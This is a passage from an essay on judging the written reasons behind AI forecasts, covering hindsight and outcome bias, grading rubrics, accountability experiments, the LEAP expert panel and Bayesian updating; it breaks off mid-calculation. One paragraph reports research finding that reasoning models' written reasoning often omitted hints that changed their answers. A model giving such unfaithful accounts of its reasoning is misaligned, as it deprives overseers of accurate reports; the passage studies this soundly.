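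*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch, each with nine listed features, and then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. The 147 decision scientists who were asked to predict the correlation for homes guessed only 0.44 on average.

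The participants also passed Nisbett and Wilson's test by describing their own weights better than observers who had seen all their choices and could earn money for accuracy. But individuals ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the questionnaires about introspection predicted who would do well. So a forecaster's confidence that she knows her own reasons doesn't help a reader much.

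Morris and colleagues made it fairly easy for participants to know their own reasons, because they listed the features and told participants beforehand to notice how they chose. An AI forecaster usually gives one number, after weeks of reading, on a question whose relevant factors nobody has listed. Her written reasons are still evidence of what led to her forecast, but readers have good reason to check them.

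### How reasons change after the outcome

A forecaster who explains herself after the event also faces hindsight bias, because knowing what happened makes the outcome seem more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect in a 1975 paper that a medical journal later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

In one of Fischhoff's experiments, students read a short account of the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave probabilities for four possible outcomes. Some read only the account. Others also read a final sentence stating which outcome had occurred, although for most of them the sentence was false. Students who read only the account gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, and those who also read that the British had won gave it 57%. Across all the events and outcomes Fischhoff tested, adding the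 sentence raised the probability of the stated outcome by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Being told an outcome also changed which facts the students thought important. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated this fact highly relevant, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it much lower. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. The average effect was still 9.2 points, so trying to ignore the outcome had hardly helped.

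People also misremember forecasts they really made. For *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students to estimate the probabilities of events during President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their estimates. About three-quarters of the students (67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months) tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The tendency to remember too low a probability for events that had not happened was much weaker. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence thinks the result fits its own profession, noting that intelligence analysts rarely appear very surprised by events.

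Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a success in 2021 with 890 participants and failures in 2024 and 2025. Hindsight bias in general is still well supported. *Hindsight bias*, a 2012 review, counted more than 800 papers that discuss it, with evidence from subjects as different as labour disputes and medical diagnosis. The size of the bias in any one group of AI forecasters is unknown.

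Some changes of mind after an outcome are sensible. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn of red and blue balls in unknown proportions. If the first four draws are two red and two blue, and the fifth is blue, a person should think blue a little more likely than before. Hindsight bias can also accompany real learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes an earlier finding that people who misremembered their estimates after learning the true values also became better at estimating new items of the same kind.

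What a forecaster learns from a surprise may therefore improve her understanding of AI but also lead her to misreport what she thought before it. A year after a rival's training method made Carla's forecast come true, she might explain the result correctly and sincerely believe that this was her explanation all along. Her new explanation can help us judge her next forecast, but it can't show that she understood the last one.

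### Defending a forecast that failed

Forecasters who were wrong are tempted instead to conclude that their reasoning was still sound. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political experts for about two decades and catalogued their excuses in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Some said they had been almost right. Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power, for example, tended to think that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had nearly succeeded. Others said that they were right but early, that the conditions for their prediction had never been met, that an outside shock had intervened, or that theirs had been the safer mistake to make.

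All of these can be true, but experts mostly used them to explain failures. Those whose predictions had come true seldom said they had almost been wrong, though some of them must have been.

A defence of a failed forecast is legitimate if the forecaster's earlier writing supports it and she would accept it from an opponent. For example, she can say "The conditions were never met" if she wrote in advance that her 80% applied only if a certain company trained a larger model. If she gave 80% without conditions, that defence is poor, because she should already have allowed for the chance that the company would change its plans. Likewise, an outside shock excuses her only if she had excluded such shocks from the forecast.

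A forecaster who claims to have been "almost right" needs evidence that the outcome was close, and that it was close for the reason she gave. If she predicted that larger models would push scores past a threshold, and a model misses it by one question out of a hundred after larger models have raised the score all year, she has a fair claim to partial credit. But she must then give up some credit whenever a model passes by one question. A forecaster who expected slow progress can make the same defence when a model passes a threshold by that margin.

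If a forecaster expected a model to pass a threshold in December and it passed the following February, she may say she was "right, but early". Readers can check this defence against the probabilities she gave for later dates. It is sound if she gave the true date a higher probability than her critics did.

People who call a forecasting mistake the safer one are judging its consequences. Overestimating the speed of AI progress may lead a government to prepare in good time, and underestimating it may save a company from a bad investment, but neither benefit is evidence that the forecaster understood AI.

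### Three checks on a rationale

The simplest check is to have forecasters write their reasons when they forecast and to store them with a date that nobody can alter. This prevents errors of memory and deliberate rewriting. It also makes the reasons more accurate, if Nisbett and Wilson are right that people's reports get worse and more stereotyped as time passes. The archive should contain every version with its forecast, so that a forecaster who wrote five rationales in a year can't point only to the one that turned out best.

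A date on a written reason shows that the forecaster had that reason in mind, but not that it affected the forecast. To test whether it did, an organiser can ask for a new forecast that assumes the main reason is false.

Suppose Esther and Hugo both give an 80% chance that a model will pass a certain threshold next year. Both write that spending on computing power will triple, and both put the chance of that at 70%. The organiser asks each of them what they would forecast if they knew spending would not triple. Esther says 75% and Hugo says 45%.

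If r is the probability of the reason, a the forecast if it is true and b the forecast if it is false, the overall forecast p should be

p = r × a + (1 − r) × b

For Hugo, 0.80 = 0.7a + 0.3 × 0.45, so a is 0.95. For Esther, a is about 0.82.

| | Esther | Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 80% | 80% |
| If spending does not triple | 75% | 45% |
| If spending triples (calculated) | 82% | 95% |
| Difference the reason makes | 7 points | 50 points |

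Hugo and Esther could write identical rationales even though spending matters a great deal to Hugo's forecast and very little to Esther's. A grader would be wrong to give them equal credit for understanding the effect of spending. If a model passes the threshold because spending tripled, Hugo's stated reason explains most of his success, while Esther would have made nearly the same forecast without it.

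The organiser can also use the formula to catch some exaggerated answers. With an overall forecast of 80% and a 70% chance that the reason is true, the lowest consistent answer is about 33%. If Hugo had said that his forecast would fall to 20%, a would have to be 106%, which is impossible. The organiser can also ask for a directly and check it against the value from the formula.

Esther's small drop may be reasonable, because she may have a second good reason, such as better training methods, that would be nearly enough by itself. Removing either reason would then change her forecast little, but removing both would change it a lot, so the organiser should ask about the reasons together as well as one at a time. If she still says 72% with every stated reason gone, most of her confidence comes from something she hasn't written down, perhaps experience she can't put into words or a general tendency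 to expect fast progress.

The wording of the question matters too. Spending might fail to triple because investors have lost interest in AI, or because companies have found a much cheaper way to train models. These causes would push a forecast in opposite directions. The organiser should say which cause to assume, or ask forecasters to average over the causes they think likely.

A more serious weakness is that this check asks people to predict their own reactions, which they can get wrong. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a passage describing the baby's messy crib. Leaving the passage out made no detectable difference to the emotional effect students reported. Yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the effect, and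 those who had not read it predicted that it would have.

An organiser with enough forecasters can copy that experiment instead of relying on self-prediction. The organiser gives a randomly chosen half of them a briefing that includes the evidence on spending, and gives the other half the same briefing without it. The difference between the two groups' forecasts measures how much the evidence changed them. This works best for evidence that most forecasters haven't already seen, and it gives an average for the group, so it can't show whether Esther was right about herself.

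The remaining check is to wait for news about the reason and see whether the forecast moves. Suppose a large company cuts its budget, and both forecasters now put the chance that spending will triple at 40%. If nothing else has changed, Hugo's forecast should fall to

0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.65

and Esther's to about 78%. If Hugo stays at 80%, spending probably mattered less to him than he said, unless he can name some other news that pushed his forecast back up. If Esther falls to 60%, it probably mattered more to her than she said. Tetlock tested political experts in a similar way, by comparing their changes of mind with the changes they had promised.

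Real news usually bears on more than one reason, so a single odd change in a forecast proves little. A forecaster who knows that someone is checking may also adjust her number to match her rationale. The check is then less useful for learning what moved her original forecast, though it may improve her later ones by making her take her stated reasons seriously.

### Forecasts from groups and from language models

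Organisers often publish a group's median (middle) forecast with a summary of the members' reasons. The summary may support a very different number from the median. Suppose all three members of a group think that a model can pass a test only if spending triples.

| Member | Chance that spending triples | Chance of a pass if it does | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Jonas | 90% | 30% | 27% |
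| Kofi | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Median | 90% | 90% | 27% |

A summary could truthfully state that most members expect spending to triple and that most think this would probably be enough. Together those two beliefs imply 81%, but the group's forecast is 27%. Jonas and Kofi reach 27% for opposite reasons, and only Ines holds both majority views. If spending triples and no model passes, the group's score won't show that Jonas was right about why, while Kofi was wrong about spending and will probably be wrong about the next question that depends on it.

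Checks on a group's rationale should therefore start with its members. The organiser can ask each member for a forecast with the main reason removed, then take the median of those forecasts. The organiser should also keep each member's probabilities for the reasons with that member's forecast. Even then, a good group record over many questions may not reflect any one member's understanding, since the member with the median forecast can change from question to question.

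Language models that forecast also write out reasons, which researchers can test more directly. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek's R1. Those models are now old, and the questions were not forecasts, so the percentages may not apply to current AI forecasters. Researchers can still use the method on forecasts by running the same question many times with and without one piece of evidence in the model's instructions. Unlike Esther, the model starts each run with no memory of its earlier answers, so the comparison does not depend on its account of its own reasons.

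## Whether better rationales go with better forecasts

A reader can grade a forecaster's written reasons without waiting for the outcome. But even if those reasons led to her forecast, the grade helps predict her accuracy only if good forecasters tend to write good rationales. Researchers have tested this on tens of thousands of rationales, mostly about politics and economics, and found a modest connection.

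### What accurate forecasters write

*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) used data from tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. In one set, from 2019, 485 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, wrote 27,507 rationales averaging 73 words. The researchers compared each forecast's Brier score with that of a consensus forecast for the same question on the same day, so nobody gained by choosing easy questions.

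Karvetski and colleagues used software to look for habits of reasoning. One was using a comparison class, a set of similar past cases that gives a base rate (how often such things happen). One forecaster, asked whether North Korea would soon launch a medium-range missile, wrote that the last known launch had been in 2017. Another speculated instead about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. The software also measured dialectical complexity, which means weighing opposing views (what they call more "howevers"), and elaborative complexity, which means piling up reasons for one side (more "moreovers").

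The use of comparison classes had a correlation of 0.18 with accuracy, dialectical complexity 0.20 and elaborative complexity (one-sided elaboration) 0.11. Longer rationales have more room for all three, and length alone had a correlation of 0.12. The researchers therefore tested which of the three predicted accuracy better than length did, and found that only comparison classes and dialectical complexity did.

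These correlations are small. If both measures follow the usual bell curve, the chance that the forecaster with the higher score on a habit is also the more accurate of two people is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation. For r = 0.20 this comes to 56%, which is only a little better than tossing a coin.

The other dataset came from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in IARPA's tournaments between 2010 and 2015. It contained 69,263 first forecasts on 481 questions, and the correlations were larger, at 0.32 for comparison classes and 0.28 for dialectical complexity. By the same formula, a reader would pick the better forecaster about 60% of the time. But these correlations combine data from untrained people working alone, trained teams and superforecasters. Trained forecasters were taught to look for comparison classes, and the training also improved their accuracy. In the fourth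 year, superforecasters wrote 83 words per rationale, compared with 28 for untrained individuals. Some of the correlation may therefore come from differences in training and teamwork.

That year, forecasters could also tick a box to say they had used a comparison class. These reports had a correlation of only 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for software analysis of their rationales. This is a reason to read a forecaster's rationale before asking her how she reasons.

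In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) studied 2,284 users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, who had given reasons for 55,099 forecasts. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, they compared the 500 most accurate users with the 500 least accurate. The accurate users wrote more, made more uncertain statements, quoted outside sources more often and referred more to the past. A program given only the text identified a user's group correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to about 65% when it had to separate roughly the better half of all users from the worse half. Zong and colleagues lacked detailed information about users' experience, which may explain both the differences in writing and the differences in accuracy.

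Their most useful result for judging AI forecasters concerns people with no track record. The program ranked forecasters it had not seen before, using only each person's first rationale. Of the 100 it ranked highest, between 64 and 67 were in the more accurate half, depending on the version of the program. When people were ranked by the Brier score of their first forecast instead, 62 of the top 100 were in that half. The first rationale was therefore at least as informative as the first score, and it was available before the question resolved.

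Hedging words such as "perhaps" are harder to interpret. Their correlation with accuracy was 0.17 in Karvetski and colleagues' 2019 data but 0.03 in the older data. Zong and colleagues also examined 16,044 notes in which 19 financial analysts forecast company earnings, and found that analysts' inaccurate forecasts contained more uncertain statements than the same analysts' accurate ones. They suggest that good forecasters admit uncertainty more often than others, but that each person is more accurate when they feel sure. A grader who rewards hedging might therefore favour better forecasters but also favour their less accurate forecasts.

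These results may not carry over to forecasts about AI. Only 15 of the 399 questions in the 2019 tournament were about technology, and the examples concern a nuclear accident and a telecoms merger. Relying on past cases could even mislead an AI forecaster. In 2022, someone who looked up how often a computer program had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad would have found no cases, and could have written a careful rationale for a forecast of 2%. Someone who looked up how quickly AI had passed earlier benchmarks would have had reason to give a higher probability. Both would have used a comparison class, so a grader has to judge which class fits the question better, and software that counts words like "last" and "average" can't make that judgment.

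### A procedure for grading rationales

The grading should start with a rubric, a list of what earns points. The one below is an invented example for AI forecasts.

| Item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | No cause | Names a cause | Explains how the cause would bring about the outcome by the deadline |
| Comparison cases | None | Mentions a past case | Gives a base rate and defends the choice of cases |
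| Counterargument | None | Mentions one | Says how much it changed the forecast |
| Evidence to watch for | None | Names a vague sign | Names a measurable fact and a date |

The rubric should not require tidy prose, because a hurried note can describe a sound mechanism. *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts* (2021) reports that crowdsourced justifications rarely fit the standard schemes for analysing arguments, even though they help in combining people's forecasts.

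The organiser then removes the forecaster's name, employer and probability, so that graders can't reward a famous laboratory or a probability they agree with. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) removed names and probabilities from rationales written for the Good Judgment Project and gave them to other trained forecasters, who were not competing with the writers. An average of 10.8 raters scored each rationale from one to five for its usefulness and for how insightfully it applied the training. Because some raters are harsher than others, the researchers measured how far each rater's scores differed from other people's scores for the same rationales and corrected for the difference.

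Removing the number from a rationale does not hide which way the forecaster leans. The phrase "no program has come close" points to a low forecast, and a grader who expects fast progress may mark the rationale down. The organiser can choose graders with different expectations and check whether each one gives higher marks to rationales that match their own view.

Graders who don't see the forecast also can't tell whether the reasons support it. They can check this in a second round by guessing the forecast from the rationale. If five graders guess about 60% and the forecaster said 90%, much of the forecaster's confidence came from something missing from the rationale.

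The organiser also needs to know whether graders agree by more than chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

where A is the share of cases on which two graders agree and C is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two graders decide whether each of 100 rationales names a mechanism. Each says yes to 70, and they agree on 80. Chance alone would give 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.52. Agreement on 80% of cases sounds high, but the graders have covered only about half the distance between chance and perfect agreement. They should probably discuss the cases they disagreed on, rewrite the rubric and grade a fresh sample.

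Using more graders helps when each is unreliable. If the marks of any two graders have a correlation of 0.3, the average marks of two groups of ten should have a correlation of

(10 × 0.3) / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 0.81

This makes the marks more consistent, but ten graders who share a mistaken theory of AI progress will also be consistent.

### Why graders should not know the outcome

Outcome bias persists even when people know that the result was a matter of chance. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students short descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician chose a heart operation with an 8% death rate. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by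 0.70.

The students may have thought the physician knew more than they did, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with 40 people and simple gambles. They told participants to assume that a fair roulette wheel settled every chance outcome and that the decision maker had no extra information. In one gamble, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Participants rated his thinking from −30 to 30.

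| What he chose | What happened | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble | He won $300 | 7.5 |
| The gamble | He won nothing | −6.5 |
| The $200 | The gamble would have won | 9.3 |
| The $200 | The gamble would have lost | 15.1 |

The result of the gamble changed the ratings even when he had not taken it.

After their first experiment on outcome bias, Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether a decision's outcome should affect its rating. Seven said no, but those seven had still rated successful decisions higher. Four of the eight wrongly believed they had ignored the outcomes.

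*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-operation cases with 692 people online. Some students in the original study had remembered and repeated their earlier ratings, so this time each person saw only one outcome. Success raised the ratings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original study. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, the effect was still 0.64.

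Hindsight bias is unlikely to explain these ratings, because Baron and Hershey told the raters the probabilities. The result may instead have drawn attention to the arguments that favoured it. Baron and Hershey found some support for this explanation in ratings of physicians' decisions, but not in ratings of patients' decisions. In AI forecasting, a grader who knows that a model passed a benchmark might find a sentence about computing power more impressive than it would have seemed when the forecaster wrote it.

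Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when the decision maker knew something the judge does not. For example, a researcher at an AI company may have left confidential results out of her rationale, and an accurate forecast makes it a little more likely that she had some. This is a reason to trust her more, but it doesn't improve the rationale she wrote.

Hiding outcomes from graders is difficult in AI because the people who can judge a proposed mechanism usually follow the news. An organiser who wants to grade rationales from 2022 about the MATH benchmark will struggle to find an expert who doesn't know that models soon did well on it. Removing the benchmark's name hardly helps, because a grader who has watched several years of fast progress will probably find "larger models will keep improving" wise and "models cannot reason" foolish, whichever benchmark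 the forecaster meant.

The best solution is to grade rationales as soon as forecasters submit them. For old rationales, the organiser can recruit graders from neighbouring fields such as statistics, who are less likely to know the outcomes but will also know less about the mechanisms. Another option is to use obscure questions whose outcomes even specialists are unlikely to remember.

An organiser who grades rationales before a question resolves can also measure how much knowing the result biases graders, by having new graders mark the same rationales afterwards. Suppose rationales for fast and slow progress both average 5 points out of 8 before a model passes the test. Afterwards, the new graders give the fast ones 6 and the slow ones 4, so knowing the result has created a two-point difference. But if the first graders had already given the fast rationales higher marks, the organiser could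 not tell whether those rationales were better or whether years of fast progress had influenced the graders.

### Rewarding forecasters for their reasoning

If good reasoning goes with accuracy, an organiser might hope to improve forecasts by rewarding good reasoning. Psychologists call this process accountability, meaning that people expect to answer for how they reached a judgment. Under outcome accountability, they answer only for the result. According to Chang and colleagues, earlier research mostly favoured process accountability, but nearly all the experiments lasted a single session and used tasks for which the experimenters knew the right answer and the best method.

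Chang and colleagues ran a longer test from August 2014 to June 2015. They randomly assigned 1,850 people to be held accountable for their process, their outcomes or both, and gave them up to 137 questions about world events. Everyone received the same training, which began with comparison classes. Half of the process score came from the blind ratings described above. The other half measured activity, such as how often people updated their forecasts, how many links they included and how many news stories they opened.

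The researchers averaged the forecasts in each group and scored the averages. Their version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2, so for a yes-or-no question it is twice the penalty used earlier. They also recorded how often raters changed their own forecasts after reading a rationale.

| Forecasters answered for | Brier score (lower is better) | Readings that changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
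| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcomes | 0.277 | 8.2% |

The group with the most persuasive rationales had the least accurate forecasts. For individual forecasters, the difference in accuracy between those held accountable for process and those held accountable for outcomes was smaller, and it disappeared when the researchers used another measure of error. The two groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, but those held accountable for outcomes were more accurate on later ones.

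In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the training more were more accurate. But rewarding people for using it did not make them more accurate than people who were held accountable only for outcomes, probably because good forecasters choose these habits when they help, whereas a reward encourages people to show them whether or not they help. Karvetski and colleagues, who analysed the same tournament, estimated that process accountability added about 21 words to a rationale and training about 16, but that training improved accuracy roughly twice as much as process accountability did. Deliberate gaming of the activity score is probably not the whole explanation, because the organisers kept its exact formula secret.

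The persuasive rationales were still useful. When raters changed their forecasts after reading one, they became more accurate 85% of the time, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group the writer belonged to. Since rationales written for process scores changed more minds, they spread more useful information. Readers can learn a lot from a well-explained rationale, but its writer is not necessarily the better forecaster.

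Chang and colleagues tested only one way of scoring process, and they acknowledge that other guidelines might work better. People who were not held accountable for anything scored much worse than people held accountable for outcomes (0.411 against 0.282), but this comparison is weaker evidence because the first group had received no training and the groups were not well matched.

For AI tournaments, rewarding both process and outcomes looks like a sensible compromise. People in the experiment who were held accountable for outcomes received new scores about three times a month, which gave them many chances to learn. Someone forecasting what AI will be like in 2040 may wait years for a first score, and so would have far fewer chances to learn.

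### Rationales in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has one of the largest collections of reasons for forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. Each month it surveys AI scientists, company leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong records, and collects their forecasts and rationales. The first three surveys produced 1.7 million words, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* to find the mechanisms people gave for fast and slow progress.

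Murphy and colleagues also found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Rationales can help explain why one expert says 30% and another says 70%, but much of the uncertainty would remain even if the experts settled all their disagreements.

The panel's forecasts have since changed. In a survey at the end of 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI model would score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that progress on benchmarks had outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. It also found that by spring 2026, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater impact than they had nine months before. In the next survey, in May and June, the median expert gave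 a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

The panel is especially useful for judging reasons because it repeats questions, which lets a grader compare a forecaster's rationale with the one she gave the year before. When she raises her forecast, the grader can see whether she has named a new mechanism or repeated her old reasons. If the mechanism is new, the grader can ask what evidence persuaded her. Otherwise, she may just be correcting a forecast that was too low.

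Graders need to know what question a rationale answers. In one LEAP question, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked people to predict what share of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match. The institute first presented the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios, but corrected the wording after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Someone answering this question might reasonably write about how experts label progress, and a grader who thought the question was about AI itself would mark that rationale unfairly.

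A summary can also lose important qualifications. After a survey about when AI would match superforecasters, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* complained that the full report differed greatly from the institute's blog post. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its complaint is still a good reason to grade the original rationales instead of published summaries.

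The analysis of mechanisms describes what the panel believes. To find out whether better rationales go with more accurate AI forecasts, researchers could grade the stored rationales blind and compare the grades with the results as questions resolve. They could then rely on evidence from AI forecasts instead of forecasts about missile launches and elections.

### Language models as graders

A person reading 250 words a minute would need over 110 hours to read 1.7 million words once, and having ten people grade each rationale would take more than 1,100 hours. A language model can read the rationales much faster and apply the same rubric to each one.

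Karvetski and colleagues trained an older program on 200 rationales to recognise comparison classes, and its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with human ratings. It relied on words such as "year", "past" and "average", so a forecaster could probably raise her score by using them without making a useful comparison. Zong and colleagues used BERT, an early language model, to distinguish the 500 best forecasters from the 500 worst. It classified 69.7% of them correctly, compared with 69.2% for a simple method that counted words and two-word phrases. BERT did up to five points better on smaller groups of more extreme forecasters, but much of the available signal was evidently in the choice of words.

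Current models can follow an argument and explain their marks, but they have biases. People who use language models as judges have often found that the models favour longer answers, text resembling their own and, in comparisons, whichever answer comes first or last. Before trusting the marks, an organiser can pad a rationale with sentences that add nothing, reverse the order of two rationales, or have a model rewrite one without changing its content, and see whether the marks change. To check whether the model favours one conclusion over another, the organiser can write pairs of rationales that are equally detailed but argue for opposite conclusions.

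A model used as a grader may also have been trained on the outcome. If its training data includes news of an AI winning Olympiad gold, telling it to ignore that result may work no better than the students' good intentions did. An older model whose training data ends before the event would avoid this problem, but would probably judge the argument less well. As with human graders, it is easier to grade rationales before the questions resolve.

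A human forecaster who has already chosen a number can ask a language model to add a base rate, two counterarguments and a list of evidence to watch for. The studies by Karvetski and Zong used rationales from before 2020, when writing a thorough one took more effort. That effort may partly explain why longer and more balanced rationales tended to accompany more accurate forecasts, and the connection may be weaker now.

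### Thorough reasons can be false

Suppose Lena and Marek both forecast a 75% chance that a model will pass a programming test by December. Lena writes that nearly all recent progress came from larger models and that companies are about to train much larger ones. Marek writes that nearly all of it came from better training methods, which are still improving. Both describe how models beat earlier benchmarks, answer a serious objection and name a result to look for by June. Under the rubric above, each earns 8 out of 8 points.

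Lena and Marek cannot both be right about the past, and both may be wrong. Their marks don't help a reader decide between them, and the outcome in December won't either, because they gave the same probability. An expert grader could give more points to the mechanism he finds more plausible, but the mark would then depend on his own theory of AI progress, which nobody has graded. However, Lena predicted that no small model would score above 50% by June, and Marek predicted that one would. Anyone can check these predictions in June without judging whose rationale is better.

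## Checking a rationale against intermediate evidence

The June test result that Lena and Marek disagree about is intermediate evidence. This term covers any observable fact that a forecaster's mechanism makes more or less likely, except the headline outcome, which is the event that determines her score. Few rationales contain a prediction as clear as Lena's, so readers usually have to work one out.

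### Turning a rationale into claims

The claim "More computing power will bring better models" can't be checked because it has no date and almost any result would fit it. An organiser can break it into the steps the forecaster expects and give each one a measurement and a deadline. The forecaster then estimates how likely each result is if her mechanism is right, and someone with a rival view estimates how likely it is if that view is right.

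The probabilities below are invented. The forecaster believes progress comes mainly from computing power, and her rival believes it comes mainly from better training methods.

| Claim to check by September | If computing power matters most | If methods matter most | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest training run uses three times as much computing power as last year's | 85% | 70% | 1.2 |
| A larger version of an existing model, trained the same way, scores ten points higher than the original | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
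| No model trained with a tenth of the largest run's computing power comes within five points of the best | 75% | 25% | 3.0 |

The ratio shows how strongly a result favours one view over the other. Growth in training runs is a necessary step in the forecaster's story, but her rival also expects it, so it does little to show who is right. The claim about small models is much more useful, because the odds on her view triple if it comes true and fall to a third if it fails. Even a dozen confirmed claims like the one about training runs could leave a forecaster with almost no evidence for her mechanism.

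The claims should also differ from the headline outcome. If the outcome is a score on one mathematics benchmark, a claim about the score on another is nearly the same prediction, because models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together.

### Reputational bets

Philip Tetlock, who catalogued political experts' excuses for failed forecasts, also asked some of them before the events for probabilities of this kind, which he called reputational bets. An expert said how confident she was in her own view of the forces at work, how likely an event was if that view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Once the outcome was known, she stated her confidence again. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, describes the test in its summary of Tetlock's book as whether experts change their beliefs as much as they should when events prove them wrong.

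Bayes' rule gives the amount by which they should change:

P(view | event) = P(view) × P(event | view) / [P(view) × P(event | view) + P(rival) × P(event | rival)]

The vertical bar means "given". Say an expert is 60% confident in her view, and thinks an event has an 80% chance if she is right and a 40% chance if her rival is. The event doesn't happen. She had given that a 20% chance under her own view and 60% under her rival's, so her confidence should fall to

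(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.33

Tetlock found that experts moved less than they had promised. He divided them into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and tolerate counterarguments. According to *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, foxes who were surprised by a result moved about 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs 19%. In the example, a typical fox would end up at about 44% and a typical hedgehog at 55%. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs became more confident in their views after events had counted against those views.

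These percentages compare experts with their own earlier statements, so they measure whether people kept their word, not whether their views were true. Some reluctance to update may be reasonable, because a surprised expert can discover that she had misjudged what her view implied. The probabilities she stated beforehand were then wrong, and the event is weaker evidence than she had thought. But she is making an excuse if she discovers this only after losing a bet.

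The review also reports that few experts spontaneously allowed for the chance that their view of the world was mistaken. The expert above should have forecast

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64

but most of Tetlock's experts would have said something close to 80%, the figure that applies only if she is right. Readers can look for the same mistake in AI forecasts. A forecaster who gives 80%, and whose rationale considers only one mechanism, has probably not asked what would happen if that mechanism failed.

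Experts can avoid losing a reputational bet by giving the event nearly the same probability under both views. They can also attribute to their rivals a foolish view that is bound to fail. So it is better to ask the rivals for their own probabilities, as in the table of claims, and to publish any bet where the two sides' probabilities are nearly equal as a sign that the event won't settle their disagreement.

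### Updating on the outcome and the path

The same arithmetic can combine a correct headline forecast with a failed intermediate prediction. Nora, an invented AI forecaster, is 60% confident that progress comes mainly from computing power. She thinks a model has an 80% chance of passing a certain threshold by December if she is right and a 40% chance if progress comes mainly from better methods. A model passes, and her confidence rises to

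(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.75

Her rationale also contained an intermediate prediction, that a larger version of an existing model would gain ten points by September. She gave this a 70% chance on her view and 20% on the rival view. It did not happen, which had a 30% chance on her view and 80% on the other, so her confidence falls to

(0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 0.53

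Although Nora's forecast came true, she should be slightly less confident in her mechanism than when she began. Someone who looked only at the outcome would have given her mechanism a 75% chance of being right.

The calculation assumes that the two events are independent within each view. In other words, if Nora's view is right, learning that the larger version failed to gain ten points must leave the chance of passing the threshold at 80%. That is doubtful, because on her view larger models are how the threshold was supposed to fall. Suppose she would really have said 95% if the larger version gained its ten points and 45% if it did not. Her overall figure is still 80%, since 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.80. But the combination that occurred, a pass without the gain, now has a probability of only 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135 on her view, instead of 0.24. On the rival view it stays at 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.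 Her confidence should then be

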